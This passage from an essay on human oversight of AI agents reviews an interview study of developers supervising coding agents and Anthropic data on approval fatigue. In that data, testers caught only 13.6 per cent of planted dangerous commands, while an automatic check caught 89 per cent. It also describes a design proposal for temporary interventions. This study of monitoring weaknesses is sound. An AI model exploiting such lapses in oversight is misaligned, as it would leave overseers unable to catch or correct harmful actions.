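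Improving a job can be worthwhile even if the people doing it don't catch more errors. Well-being is one of the two stated goals of human factors, so making a tedious task less tedious is a good reason to introduce a filter. But an employer who introduces one for that reason shouldn't present it as a safety measure without checking whether it improves safety.

### Developers who see the result

Software developers who oversee AI agents have much of the control that the tutors lacked. These agents plan a task, write and change code, and use other software with little help. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025, including 12 at Microsoft, where the researchers themselves worked. The developers described four kinds of oversight:

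1. Before assigning a task, they set limits, such as a list of things the agent must never delete.
2. They worked out a plan with the agent, often splitting the task into pieces small enough to test separately.
3. They could watch the agent as it worked and interrupt it, but they rarely did.
4. They reviewed the finished code.

The tutors' job was almost entirely the fourth. The developers could also correct an instruction, restart the agent and see what changed. This gave them control similar to the operator control that reduced downtime in factories. Some developers took reviewing very seriously. One read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked.

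But the developers also took shortcuts. Some looked at the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the agent's summary of its changes. When they knew little about a subject, they tended to trust the agent. One released a feature written in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after checking that the lines "looked legit".

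So authority and a visible result don't guarantee careful review. The developers had a lot of unfamiliar code to read, and they had to reread it after each correction in case the agent had changed something else. One developer found that even a small change, such as a different font size, took a long time in code they hadn't written.

Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can examine. This seems fair for a prototype that nobody will use, but relying on tests is riskier when the agent also writes them. If a shop deducts discounts before tax, an agent whose code deducts them after tax may make the same mistake in its tests, which will then pass. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when their results agreed, but agreement helps only to the extent that the agents' mistakes are independent.

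In the interviews, developers described how they worked, but nobody counted the errors they missed. Most of their tasks were small enough that they could check the result instead of watching the agent work. Agents now often complete tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which leaves more to review at the end and more time for something to go wrong before anyone looks.

### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

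Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 97 per cent of these requests but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent showed them.

The first figure, like a low override rate, doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is more informative. Partway through each session, the experiment replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent for testers who had already answered 50 or more requests.

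An automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing that this check should replace the requests, so it had an interest in the check doing better. The testers were also working in a practice environment, and people may be more careful with their own projects. But the drop during a session is unsurprising when the task is to press "approve" repeatedly.

The results also show that a person would add little to the automatic check. The check allowed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the testers had rejected only six of those. Using both would have stopped 89.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone. The testers caught about 5 per cent of the commands that the check missed, compared with 13.6 per cent overall, so the commands that were hard for the software seem to have been hard for people too.

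In August 2026 Anthropic made the check the default for individual and team subscriptions. The agent goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This is probably a better division of work for most developers, since it removes hundreds of dull decisions and leaves them to review plans, which they evidently have opinions about. They may reject a plan as much for taste as for an error, but a rejection at least shows that they read it.

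Many users had already moved away from approving every step. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used the agent fewer than 50 times let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent among those with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

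Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users watch the agent and step in when necessary, and argues that good oversight doesn't require approving every action. The argument is sound, but the interruptions are weak evidence that users are watching. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32 per cent of cases). In another 17 per cent, they found the agent slow, stuck or excessive. People can interrupt for these reasons without looking for dangerous actions, and the developers in the interviews said they rarely watched.

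### Stepping in without stopping the system

If overseers are to intervene only when it matters, the system has to make intervening easy. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes that designers plan for this from the start. An intervention changes what an automated system does for a limited time or in a particular case, and the system then carries on as before. It differs from an emergency stop, which ends the process, and from reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently.

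The driver of a self-parking car, for example, might pause it while small children walk past, or steer briefly to keep the wheels off the soil around a tree. The car then resumes parking, and the driver doesn't have to remember to switch anything back on. Herrmann adds that intervention should be the exception. If people have to correct a system repeatedly, its owner should reconfigure or replace it.

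Most of the examples below come from industry, but the same kinds of intervention could apply to the learning assistant.

| Intervention | Herrmann's example | A possible version for the tutors |
|---|---|---|
| Reject a result | Ignore a warning that a pump needs replacing | Withdraw a misleading answer |
| Change a single decision | Order a different quantity of goods from the one the AI chose | Rewrite the answer for that student |
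| Change a rule for one case | Allow larger pressure fluctuations before the warning | Give one struggling student fuller hints |
| Explore the effect of a change | Check whether the new limit would have missed earlier pump failures | Run old conversations with the new hints |

The tutors read conversations after they had ended, so the first three would often come too late. But Herrmann's scheme also includes temporary changes to future cases. A tutor who thought the assistant gave too much away could have it ask for the student's own attempt first, on one exercise for one week, and then compare those conversations with earlier ones. The tutor would finally see what effect a suggestion had, and a bad one would last only a week.

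Herrmann supports the proposal with examples rather than trials, and tutors would still need an agreed standard. Eight tutors with different ideas about hints could give students eight different assistants, which would be unfair if the exercises counted towards a grade. The plant operator in Herrmann's example can risk ignoring a warning to see what happens because she has a spare pump ready. A student who gets a week of bad help has no such backup, so the lecturer would need to decide which settings tutors may change, and have someone else look at the first few conversations after each change.
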